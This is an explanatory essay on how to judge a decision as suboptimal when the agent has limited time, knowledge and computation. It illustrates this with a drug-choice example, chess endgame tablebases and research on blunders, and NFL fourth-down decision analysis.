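# What it means to call a decision suboptimal when the agent has limited time, knowledge and computing power

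## What has to be settled before a decision can be called suboptimal

A decision is suboptimal when the agent that made it, whether a person, an organisation or a machine, had a better option. The standard that ranks the agent's options as better or worse is called a criterion of optimality. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and philosophers usually use the word "suboptimal" to compare what an agent did with a benchmark, which is the best performance according to such a criterion. Critics often leave the criterion unstated, and two people who disagree about whether a decision was suboptimal may have different criteria in mind.

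Economists traditionally took an agent without limits as their benchmark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent, *homo economicus*, as someone who has complete information about the options, foresees the consequences of each and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. Real agents lack the time, knowledge and computing power to do this. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the unlimited agent with one whose information and computing power match what organisms actually have, and he named the subject "bounded rationality". His proposal raised the problem of how far to lower the benchmark. A benchmark that nobody can reach makes every decision suboptimal, but lowering it to fit whatever the agent happened to do would mean that no decision could be called suboptimal.

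### A doctor, a patient and three drugs

A medical case, adapted from Frank Jackson's paper *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) with numbers added, shows what a criterion has to contain. Dr Jill must choose among three drugs for her patient John, whose body is in one of two states, and she cannot tell which. Drug A brings him most of the way back to health in either state, which is worth 80 on a scale where a complete cure is worth 100. Drug B cures him in state 1 and is worth 0 in state 2. Drug C does the reverse.

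| Drug | State 1 | State 2 | Average at even odds | Average at 90% for state 1 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Regret, in the last column, is the difference between what a drug yields in a given state and what the best drug for that state would have yielded.

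Suppose the two states are equally likely and Jill gives A. Whether she chose badly depends first on her option set, meaning everything she could have done. Among the three drugs, A has the highest average, 80 against 50 for each of the others. Now suppose she could also run a test that always identifies the right cure. If testing reduces the value of the outcome by 5 points, testing and then curing John is worth 95 in both states, and A is suboptimal by 15 points. If testing reduces it by 25 points, testing and then curing him is worth 75, and A is the better choice in both states. A critic of Jill's prescription therefore has to specify which alternatives she had, including ones she never considered.

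Whether a decision is suboptimal depends just as much on the information used to judge it. Once John's state comes to light, either B or C will turn out to have been worth 100, so in hindsight A will look 20 points too low. Jill knows this when she writes the prescription, but she cannot tell which of the other drugs is better, and a blind guess between them is worth only 50. Given what she knew at the time, A was her best choice. An observer could also judge her choice by information she didn't have but could easily have found. For example, John's chart may contain a laboratory result that makes state 1 much more likely, and Jill may not have opened it. An observer who calls her choice suboptimal has to say whether the standard is what she had in mind, what she could easily have found out, or the facts.

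The verdict also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. The figure of 80 for partial recovery is a judgement about how bad it is to stay somewhat ill. A patient who dreaded that might put it at 40, in which case B and C would each beat A at even odds. Convention is often a poor substitute for such a judgement. The economist Charles Manski gives an example from medical trials in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). Researchers usually hold the chance of wrongly declaring a difference between two treatments at 5%, and the chance of missing a real difference at 10 to 20%. Manski points out that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for those percentages and leaves out how much patients lose when either error occurs. A loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each kind of error is, would have to supply that.

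The criterion also has to account for the agent's limits. An observer can treat them as removing options (the hospital has no test) or as something that counts against an option (the test exists, but Jill would spend an hour arranging it). The observer can also account for them by judging Jill's habit of giving the safe drug whenever she is in doubt, rather than a single prescription. A good habit will produce some prescriptions that look poor when judged individually. For a machine, the observer can judge the whole program it runs, which is the idea behind a standard called bounded optimality.

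### Which verdicts depend on the rule

What remains is the rule that combines values and information into a ranking. Write *w(c, s)* for the worth of option *c* in state *s*. The most familiar rule is to maximise expected utility: multiply each *w(c, s)* by the probability of *s*, add up the products, and choose the option with the largest total. Manski sets beside it two rules for people who do not find any particular set of probabilities credible. Maximin looks only at the worst outcome of each option and selects the option whose worst outcome is highest. Minimax regret takes the largest regret that each option could incur and selects the option for which that figure is smallest. In symbols:

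- expected utility: choose *c* to maximise Σ P(*s*) · *w(c, s)*
- maximin: choose *c* to maximise min over *s* of *w(c, s)*
- minimax regret: choose *c* to minimise max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w(d, s)* − *w(c, s)*]

At even odds, all three rules lead to A. If the probability of state 1 rises to 90%, B has an expected value of 90 against A's 80, so anyone who maximises expected value will call A suboptimal. The two are equal at 80%. Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so both still lead to A, whose minimum payoff is 80 against B's 0 and whose maximum regret is 20 against B's 100.

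How strange that seems depends on where the 90% came from. If it rests on the records of thousands of similar patients, ignoring it seems to disregard good evidence. If it is Jill's hunch, refusing to risk John's recovery on it is defensible. Theorists also disagree about how to define expected utility, notably over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted.

When state 1 is 90% likely, however, C is worse than A under all three rules. Its average is 10 against A's 80, its worst outcome is 0 against 80, and its largest regret is 100 against 20. Jill can therefore know that C is a poor choice without first deciding which of the three rules is right. She still needs her information to compare the averages, because C would have the highest average if state 2 were more than 80% likely.

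Ruling out a fourth drug, D, worth 70 in both states, would require neither probabilities nor a choice among the rules, because A is better whatever John's state. Decision theorists say that A *dominates* D, and they also use the term for an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Jeff Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that one should discard dominated options. They add the condition that identifying those options takes no resources, which matters a good deal for bounded agents. They see no single optimal way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ones, and quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that cases with a best decision rule "are rare and uninteresting".

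Under minimax regret, a treatment that no patient receives can still change how many patients should receive the others, so the available options must be listed carefully. Suppose the patients in a ward all share the same unknown state, and the hospital has run out of C. Manski gives a formula for dividing patients between two treatments so as to keep the largest regret as small as possible. With A fixed at 80 and B somewhere between 0 and 100, the formula puts a fifth of the ward on B and the rest on A. The ward then averages 84 in state 1 and 64 in state 2, each 16 below the best available treatment. Once C is back in stock, minimax regret puts every patient on A, because the best available result in state 2 is now C's 100 instead of A's 80. Under expected utility or maximin, adding a treatment that no patient receives would not change how patients are divided among the others.

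### Comparison without a best option

Calling a decision suboptimal requires a ranking of the options, though a partial ranking is enough. It doesn't require knowing which option is best, or even that a best option exists.

If Jill gives D when she could have given A, she has done worse than she could have, and she can judge this without knowing whether the pharmacy also stocks something worth 95. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar point about justice, which he thinks we can judge without first describing the perfectly just arrangement, though people often suppose otherwise. In *Reason and Justice*, he argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying an optimal alternative. He distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. The two coincide when every pair of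 options can be compared, but sometimes a reasonable person cannot rank a pair.

David Emmanuel Gray's course slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, describe a choice between saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a larger sum. The person prefers the larger prize to the smaller one but does not judge the life to be better than, worse than, or equal to either prize. The person can't be indifferent between the life and the smaller prize, because the larger prize would then have to be better than the life. No option is at least as good as all the others, so none is optimal. Saving the life and taking the larger prize are both maximal, because no option is better than either. Taking the smaller prize is still a mistake, since the larger one was available.

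Readers who think the life obviously comes first can substitute two careers, or two treatments with very different side effects, and the structure of the problem stays the same. People may also have to choose before they have finished comparing the options, as in this case, where John needs treatment today. Sen (1997) calls this "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

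The philosopher John Pollock gave a more extreme case, in which no option is even maximal. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it from his 1983 paper. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves for ever. Whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next would have been better, and never drinking it is worst of all. On a strict reading every choice is suboptimal, so the word no longer separates good choices from bad ones. The choices can still be ranked, though, and opening the bottle tonight is worse than opening it in ten years.

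If a wine keeps improving forever, whether there is a benchmark for judging when to drink it depends on how it improves. Suppose its quality after *n* years is 100 × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)), which is 90 after nine years and 99 after ninety-nine. The quality never reaches 100, but the owner can get as close as he likes by waiting, so any date can be judged by how far it falls short of 100. If the quality is simply *n*, it has no upper limit to measure against, and every date falls infinitely short. A limit on the owner can create a best option. An owner who knows when he will die, and loses nothing by waiting, should drink the wine on his last day, whereas an owner who lived forever would have no best day.

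Pollock's *Against Optimality* argues that agents cannot judge plans directly by their expected values, because plans differ in scope and interact with plans the agent has already adopted. There are also too many plans to compare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports his calculation that a week with 300 decisions, each between two alternatives, allows 2³⁰⁰ plans, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock concluded that even in ordinary planning, plans with the highest expected utility may not exist, and that real agents could not find them if they did. He advised agents to adopt a good master plan, revising it whenever they find a better one.

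According to a review of Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting*, asking what people should do given their actual limits of memory and calculation amounts to asking how one could optimally design agents with those limits. On that reading, optimality is still the standard for an agent's design, even though Pollock rejects it as a standard for plans.

### Good enough

Simon had already named the strategy of settling for an acceptable option. To *satisfice* is to go through the options until one meets a set level of acceptability, the aspiration level, and take it. His reasons were practical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a search for a flat. To optimise, the searcher would have to list every available flat, score each on rent, size, distance and noise, and weight the scores by the chance of getting it. Much of that information is missing, and some of the probabilities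 can't realistically be estimated, such as the chance that flat B will still be on the market if the landlord of flat A turns down an offer. A satisficer only needs to compare the current flat with the aspiration level.

Whether satisficing replaces optimising or is a form of it has been disputed ever since. Simon wrote of people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which suggests that satisficing is second best. On another common reading, he meant satisficing to be the standard of rational action, so someone who takes the first acceptable flat fully meets that standard. The economist Kenneth Arrow held instead that the procedures of bounded agents are fully optimal once the cost of computation is counted along with the other costs and benefits. Most researchers now agree with him at least in treating bounded rationality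 as optimisation under constraints.

Jill's choice could fit any of these descriptions. Suppose her aspiration level is 75 and she works down a list of drugs. She passes over D at 70, stops at A, and never considers the test, which would subtract 5 points. As a single act, her choice is 15 points below the best available. As a procedure, it may be just right, if looking further would have taken time worth more than 15 points to her other patients. We can't tell from her behaviour alone which description fits. To call it optimal, we would need to know how much time more searching would have taken from her other patients and what it was likely to find, and Jill knew neither. Anyone who calls it satisficing has to explain why the aspiration level was 75. A buyer who takes the first car on the lot has an aspiration level that is too low, and working out the right level may take as much effort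 as optimising.

Accounting for the resources that thinking uses raises another difficulty, which the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated with a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory assumes that agents know everything that follows logically from what they know, so a bettor who complied with it fully would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to account for these resources. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. The basic worry is that deciding how long to think also requires thought.

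### Coherence and accuracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the standards used in this field into two kinds. A coherence standard tests whether an agent's choices or beliefs fit together. If Jill prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, her preferences run in a circle, and we can tell that something is wrong without examining a patient. The best-known result about coherence is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person can rank all gambles without circles, and the ranking meets conditions of continuity and independence, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. The theorem does not specify what to value. An accuracy standard tests whether judgements or decisions get the right result in the world.

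An agent can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose Jill is certain, for no good reason, that state 1 has a probability of 90%, and so gives B. Her choice fits her belief, but if the two states are equally common, her patients average 50 when A would have given them 80. Her colleague assigns each state a probability of 60%, which is incoherent because the two must add up to 100%. He feels torn and gives A, and his patients get 80. Pursuing one standard can even make it harder to meet the other. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested in 1969 that a method of choosing which sometimes produces circular preferences might prove better, after allowing for the difficulty of evaluating the options and for errors of judgement.

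Judging decisions by their accuracy also depends on values. Fewer than 3% of credit card transactions are fraudulent, so a detector that labels every transaction legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but catches no fraud. To explain what is wrong with this detector, we have to say how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm. The right balance between missed cases and false alarms may be different for detecting cancer, even if the cancer is as rare as the fraud.

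### Ought, can and blame

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Abe, pinned under a ten-ton truck, and Beth, standing nearby. Beth has no obligation to lift the truck, though she may well be obliged to phone for help. Applied to thinking, the principle rules out some famous demands, such as the demand that all of a person's beliefs be consistent. A person with 140 logically independent beliefs would have to check about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to be sure of that, which nobody can do.

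The epistemologists Richard Feldman and Earl Conee resist applying the principle to belief. They imagine a person whose evidence supports a conclusion they are psychologically unable to accept. For example, a mother may be unable to bring herself to weigh the evidence against her son, but her evidence still seems to support believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also point out that teachers set standards for a top mark that most students cannot reach. That example is weaker, because *some* student can presumably reach them, and it would be silly to set a mark that no student could ever earn.

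Calling a decision "suboptimal" can avoid much of this dispute, because ranking one decision below another doesn't imply that the agent should have made the better one. We can rank Jill's prescription below what a hospital with a free and perfect test would have prescribed, and the comparison may be useful to whoever sets the hospital's budget. It is a mistake only if someone uses it to criticize Jill. A standard for evaluating decisions also doesn't have to be a method for making them, just as Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic but aren't used to teach children to add.

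Calling a decision irrational is a stronger and vaguer criticism than calling it suboptimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes seven meanings of "rationality", including coherence, fit with experience and the worthiness of one's aims, and raises the possibility of retiring the word. Blame is a separate matter, since it depends on what an agent could be expected to know and care about.

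Fred Feldman, who also discusses Jackson's case, warns that expected utility doesn't make the moral side easy. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and critics object that this theory is impracticable. Some utilitarians have switched to expected utility in reply, but Feldman argues that this gives them no good answer.

Jill's prescriptions show that a decision can fall short in hindsight, be irrational or deserve blame without being all three. At even odds she gives A, which turns out to be 20 points worse than the best drug for John's actual state, but her choice was neither irrational nor blameworthy. On another day, at the same odds, she gives B because its box was nearest. John happens to be in state 1 and recovers fully. B was the best drug in hindsight but a poor choice given what she knew, and if any of her prescriptions deserves a reprimand,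 it is this one. On a third occasion the laboratory mixes up two samples and tells her that state 1 is 90% likely. She gives B, but John is in state 2 and the drug does nothing for him. She maximised expected value on the best information she had, so the laboratory is at fault. In the fourteenth hour of a shift, she forgets that A exists and gives D, which is worse than A in both states, but whoever drew up the rota may be to blame for that mistake.

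## Chess endgames: a benchmark that is known exactly

In a chess endgame with few pieces left, the rules supply nearly everything needed to define optimal play. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, both players see the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. Programmers have built endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play from every arrangement of a small number of pieces. An observer can use them to check whether a move was a mistake, however strong the player.

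### Working backwards from checkmate

A program that builds a tablebase starts from the end of the game. It takes a fixed set of pieces, such as king and queen against king, and generates every legal arrangement of them, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It then labels the positions:

1. If the player to move is checkmated, meaning that the king is under attack and cannot escape, the position is a loss for that player.
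2. If the player to move can reach a position already labelled as a loss for the opponent, the position is a win.
3. If the player has legal moves but all of them lead to positions labelled as wins for the opponent, the position is a loss.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to label. Neither side can force mate in the positions that remain, so they are draws.

In one example, Black's king is on c8, White's queen is on h7, White's king is on c6, and it is Black's move. The queen controls the row in front of Black's king, so the king can go only to b8 or d8. White then mates by moving the queen to b7 or d7, respectively, where White's king protects it. Both of Black's moves lead to wins for White, so the position is a loss for Black. One move earlier, with White's king on c5 and White to move, the position is a win for White, because the king can move to c6. When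 a capture or a promoted pawn changes the set of pieces, the program looks up the result in a table it has already built.

Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player to move, and write *P·m* for the position after move *m*. The value of a position *P* is then

v(*P*) = max over *m* of −v(*P·m*)

with a minus sign because the opponent moves next. Game theorists call this the minimax value. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that with few pieces on the board a computer can find it exactly, without the rules of thumb that chess programs use to estimate other positions. A move is an error if and only if −v(*P·m*) is lower than v(*P*). No move can raise the value and at least one always preserves it, so a player who is already lost cannot make an error.

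This is the maximin rule applied to the opponent's replies. The rule is more natural here than in Dr Jill's case because a chess opponent, unlike an illness, is trying to bring about the worst outcome.

The tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except the rare ones in which castling is still possible. They cover only some eight-piece positions, but Lichess, a chess website that hosts the tables, estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in games.

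### Who makes mistakes, and where

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to study human error in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They started with about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept the positions with six or fewer pieces in which the player to move was not already lost, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. They called a move a blunder if it lowered the minimax value. They chose not to use a chess engine, a program that searches ahead and estimates who is winning, because an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result.

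Their main measure of difficulty was the *blunder potential*, the number of legal moves that are blunders divided by the total number of legal moves. If 15 of 20 legal moves are blunders, it is 0.75, which is also how often somebody moving at random would blunder. People blunder much less often. The researchers fitted a simple model in which a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential β, the predicted blunder rate is β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β). The best-fitting *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players, and at 0.9 it gives about 38% and 8%.

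More skilled players blundered less, but the position often affected the blunder rate more than skill did. Chess players have Elo ratings, which summarise their past results. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and only a handful of people have ever been above 2800. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a drop of 600 rating points did. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate rose sharply when a player had almost no time left, but extra time beyond about ten seconds made almost no difference.

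To compare skill, time and difficulty directly, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. Exactly half the moves in the sample were blunders.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

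The figure for ratings is low partly because the positions varied so much, from those with a single bad move to those with a single good one. When the researchers looked separately at 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone gave 62% accuracy, time alone gave 54%, and the two together gave 63%. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has explained why.

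A move that turns a win into a draw is an error whether a grandmaster or a beginner plays it. But if we judge players by counting their errors, without checking how dangerous their positions were, some could easily look worse than others only because they faced more dangerous positions.

### Choices that the table leaves open

If a player has a forced win and five moves preserve it, all five are equally good by this criterion. To rank them, we have to value something besides the result, most obviously speed. Some tablebases measure speed by counting the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to either checkmate or a winning capture. In one textbook position, White can take a rook at once and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. Taking the rook is suboptimal if we count moves to checkmate, but best if we count moves to either checkmate or a winning capture.

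Speed can also affect the result. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves to win if both players ignore this rule, so the position may have a different value under tournament rules. The standard seven-piece tables take the rule into account. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes the play they allow as perfect "with regard to outcome", which doesn't specify how fast the win is.

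A harder problem is that the minimax value assumes a perfect opponent. Suppose two moves both keep a draw, but the opponent has a 30% chance of making a losing mistake after the first and only a 5% chance after the second. If a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, the first move is worth 0.65 on average and the second 0.525, but the table treats them as equal. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that passing up the move that is harder to answer could count as a kind of blunder, but they kept the purer minimax definition.

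The same reasoning can favour a move that the table marks as an error. If a player gives up a certain draw for a theoretically lost position, and this opponent finds the refutation only one time in five and otherwise loses, the gamble yields 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the draw. In a position that is already lost, all moves tie at zero, but one may allow mate next move while another requires forty accurate moves from the opponent. A player who wants the best likely result against a real person has to choose by expected utility, which requires probabilities that tablebases don't contain.

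Two recent studies suggest that such differences are real, although both rely on engine estimates instead of tablebases. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish evaluates as almost exactly level and compared the results of human games with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points, and the same side tended to be favoured when Park checked a separate group of accounts. The study is a preprint without peer review, and players who choose a particular opening may simply be better at it than their ratings suggest. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) examined about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, using a measure of how hard it is for players of different strengths to find the engine's main line. Experts had difficulty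 mainly in balanced positions, whereas beginners had difficulty almost everywhere, so a move's practical chances depend on the opponent's strength.

### Thinking against the clock

No person can compute the table, and a player at the board has only a few minutes and their own memory to work with. There are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, and one of the machines that the programmer Bojun Guo used to generate the seven-piece tables had more than a terabyte of memory.

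One response is to lower the benchmark. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares people's moves with those of an engine about as strong as they are. This can show how people differ from an equally limited calculator, but a move that both would choose may still lose the game. Another response is to keep the original standard for moves and judge separately how well the player used the available time.

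Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, asked whether people think longer when thinking is worth more. They analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million Lichess games, mostly from the middle of the game, where no tablebase applies. For each position they ran Stockfish twice, looking one half-move ahead and then fifteen, and treated the deeper result as the truth. They expressed the value of a position as a probability of winning, ignoring the clock. The *benefit of computation* is how much better the deep search's move is than the shallow search's move, with both valued by the deep search. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. In one example, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen, which lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The deep search recommends offering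 a trade of queens, which prevents the attack, so the benefit is large.

Players thought longer when the benefit was higher, under all eleven time limits. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time spent on a move increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting clock in each. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, though the difference was modest.

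This measure relies on hindsight, because it uses what deeper thought would reveal, which the player can't know before thinking. Russek and colleagues also calculated an *expected* benefit. They assumed the player had an uncertain estimate of each candidate move's value, and averaged over the ways that further thought might change the ranking. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better, even in positions where deeper search left the preferred move unchanged, because the player could not have known that beforehand. The calculation still used some hindsight, since the researchers set the amount of uncertainty by comparing the shallow evaluation with the deep one.

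They also measured how much using up time lowers a player's chance of winning, from how often players with a given position and number of seconds left went on to win. Each further second used lowered the chance by more than the last, and the loss was greater when the clock was low. An ideal player, who weighed this loss perfectly against the benefit of thinking, would think longer as the benefit rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Real players showed the same pattern, though they differed from the ideal in detail. The ideal player speeds up as the clock runs down, whereas people moved fastest at the beginning of the game, perhaps because they had prepared their openings, and at the end. The results are good evidence that people respond to the value of thinking, but they do not establish that people think for the right length of time.

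The economics paper *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) tests for that more directly. A player who allocates time optimally should stop thinking when another second would improve the winning chances on the board by as much as it reduces them on the clock. Howard estimated both quantities from Lichess games played in April 2017. He matched moves by the same player, at the same turn and with a similar engine evaluation, from games with different time limits. A direct comparison of quick and slow moves would be misleading because people think longer when they are in difficulty. Anderson and colleagues found that slower moves were more often blunders, even in the same position.

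In games of thirty seconds, one minute and five minutes, the benefit of thinking for an extra second was about half the harm of having a second less on the clock. Howard roughly calculated that players thought for about 40% too long, though the five-minute result would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Weaker players were mainly responsible for the excess. Howard detected no misuse of time among the best players, but this does not show that they used it perfectly.

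### A bad move after a good use of time

Suppose Maya has a won endgame and twenty seconds left. If she moves at once, she has an 80% chance of choosing a winning move and, if she does, a 90% chance of winning the game before her time runs out. Ten more seconds of thought would raise the first figure to 90% but lower the second to 70%. Moving at once gives her a 72% chance of winning, against 63% if she waits. She moves at once, and her move turns the win into a draw.

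Maya's move was suboptimal, since other legal moves would have kept the win. Her decision about how long to think was optimal given what she knew. These verdicts do not conflict, because one is about which move to play and the other is about how long to think. If she had waited and found the winning move, her decision to wait would still have been worse by nine percentage points. We could also ask whether her move was the best one given what she had worked out by then. If she had seen that it allowed a draw and played it anyway, lack of time would not excuse it. The tablebase and the time record don't show what she had seen. An observer could also judge the whole routine by which she divides her time, as some computer scientists judge whole programs.

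Howard reports a real case in which one verdict improved while the other worsened. When a player's clock runs low, Lichess beeps and changes the colour of the clock. Players responded by moving faster, and their average mistake got bigger. Howard counts the change as an improvement because they had been spending too long on each move.

That conclusion assumes that only the current game matters. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, by Schut, Russek and colleagues, links time spent thinking to how much players learn. If players learn from the thinking itself, a beginner who takes longer over a move may lose more games this week but win more next year. Whether the beginner is thinking too long then depends on how much those later games are worth.

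## Fourth downs in American football: an agreed goal and an estimated benchmark

Almost everyone agrees that a football coach is trying to win. But nobody can look up the chance of winning from a given position, as a chess player can look up the result of an endgame. Analysts estimate it from past games, so when they call a coach's decision suboptimal, the mistake may be in their estimate.

### Go for it, punt or kick a field goal

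An American football field is 100 yards long. The team with the ball tries to get it across the opponent's goal line for a touchdown, which is worth six points and nearly always a seventh from the kick that follows. It has four plays, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it manages that, it gets four more. "Fourth and 2" means that a team is on its last play and still needs two yards. Its coach has three options:

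- Go for it, by running an ordinary play. If the play falls short, the opponent takes over where it ended.
- Punt, which means kicking the ball far downfield. The opponent gets the ball but has further to go.
- Try a field goal, a kick between two posts worth three points. If the kick misses, the opponent usually takes over from where the kicker stood.

In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), the economist David Romer used this choice to test the assumption that competition forces firms to make the best decisions. Clubs in the National Football League (NFL) looked like a favourable case for it. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth left their jobs each year. They faced the same decision repeatedly and could watch what their rivals did. According to the July 2005 version of the paper, teams went for it on only 118 of 2,672 fourth downs in the first quarters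 of games from 1998 to 2000.

### Points as a stand-in for winning

Romer compared the options by expected points instead of the chance of winning. Late in a game that would be a mistake, because a team that trails by two points with seconds left would much rather have three certain points than a three-in-seven chance of seven, although both average three points. Expected points are a better guide in the first quarter, when nobody knows which points will decide the game and the end of the half is too far off to matter.

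To check that early points are a good stand-in for winning, Romer built artificial games by adding together the first-half scores of pairs of real games with similar betting odds. This method excluded the tactics that teams adopt late in a game because of the score. Three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and seven raised it by 16.2, or 2.4 times as much. Seven is only 2.33 times three, so counting points slightly undervalues touchdowns, if anything.

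He then defined 101 situations, most of them a first down at a particular yard line. The value *V* of a situation is the number of points by which the team with the ball can expect to outscore an equally good opponent from then on. It satisfies

V(now) = average of [*P* + *B* · V(next)]

where *P* is the team's net score before the next situation, and *B* is 1 if the team still has the ball then and −1 if the opponent has it. Each value depends on the others, but a computer can set them all to zero, work out the averages from real plays, put the results back into the formula and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Romer used a regression that is equivalent to this, and smoothed the values so that they changed gradually from one yard line to the next.

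From 11,112 situations in 732 games, he estimated that a first down is worth −1.6 points on a team's own 1-yard line, about zero on its own 15, and 5.55 on the opponent's 1. A team that has just scored must kick the ball to its opponent, which is worth −0.6 points on average to the scoring team. A touchdown is therefore worth about 6.4 points and a field goal 2.4.

On fourth down at the opponent's 2-yard line, a field goal is almost certain to succeed. A try for a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven, and when it fails the opponent starts two yards from its own goal line, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that failed. The try is therefore worth about 3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6 points (Romer's own estimate is 3.7), compared with 2.4 for the kick. Romer calculated that going for it would raise the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for one play.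 Teams in his sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

Teams went for it so rarely that Romer had to estimate the value of trying from 4,733 third-down plays, working out what each would have been worth on fourth down. He compared these estimates with the results of 1,338 real fourth-down attempts from all four quarters and found almost no difference on average.

Romer estimated that going for it was better on 1,068 of the first-quarter fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. They went for it on nine of the other 1,604, where kicking was better. In their own half, teams should have gone for it whenever they needed less than about four yards. These mistakes had a modest total effect because they affected few plays. Romer estimated that better decisions throughout the game would win a typical team about one more game every three seasons.

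### Could the coaches have been right?

Coaches know things that the averages leave out, such as how strong the wind is or how well the opposing defence is playing, and Romer accepted that they should not follow the averages mechanically. But this information could justify the whole pattern of their decisions only if it weighed against going for it on the great majority of fourth downs and very strongly in favour on the rest. Their rare attempts should then have gone much better than average, but they did not.

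Fear of losing doesn't explain the kicks either. One team wins and the other loses, so a coach who hates losing should still choose whatever gives the best chance of winning. Romer considered two other explanations. Coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing the chance of winning fall during a game, or coaches may misjudge the odds.

Romer calculated how much coaches would have to dislike a fall in their chance of winning for it to explain their punts. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, a team that punts has a 51% chance of winning. Going for it succeeds 64% of the time and raises the chance to 57%, while failure lowers it to 47%, so the average is about 53%. To be indifferent between the two options, a coach must care about three times as much about a fall below 51% as about an equal rise above it. Romer could not tell from his data whether coaches had such a preference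 or were making mistakes, but he pointed out that a preference would last, whereas mistakes should become rarer as data and computing improved.

### How much a few thousand games can show

Analysts now usually estimate the chance of winning directly. They train a machine-learning model on past plays to predict whether the team with the ball went on to win, using information such as the score, the time left and the position on the field. Two well-known analysts, Ben Baldwin and Brian Burke, publish recommendations from such models. In *Analytics, have some humility* (2023, published in *The American Statistician* in 2025), Brill, Yurko and Wyner objected that analysts were far too confident in these estimates.

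Their own model used 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but those plays came from only 4,101 games. The roughly 56 first-down plays in a game all share the same recorded winner, so a lucky catch in the last minute can change the result for all of them.

To measure how much this matters, Brill, Yurko and Wyner invented a toy version of football in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (2024). On each play, the ball moves one step left or right at random. They could compute the true chance of winning by working backwards from the last play, much as programmers build a tablebase. They then trained a model on 4,101 simulated games. It was only as accurate as a model trained on 56% as many plays with independent results. Real football has many more situations, so they expect the loss of information there to be greater.

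For real games, Brill and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data (bootstrapping). They drew games at random from the record, putting each one back, so that some games appeared several times and others not at all. Within each game they resampled the drives, the periods when one team has the ball. They trained a new model on the resampled data and repeated the process until they had 101 models. If the better option on a given fourth down changes from model to model, the original recommendation may reflect chance in past games more than a real advantage.

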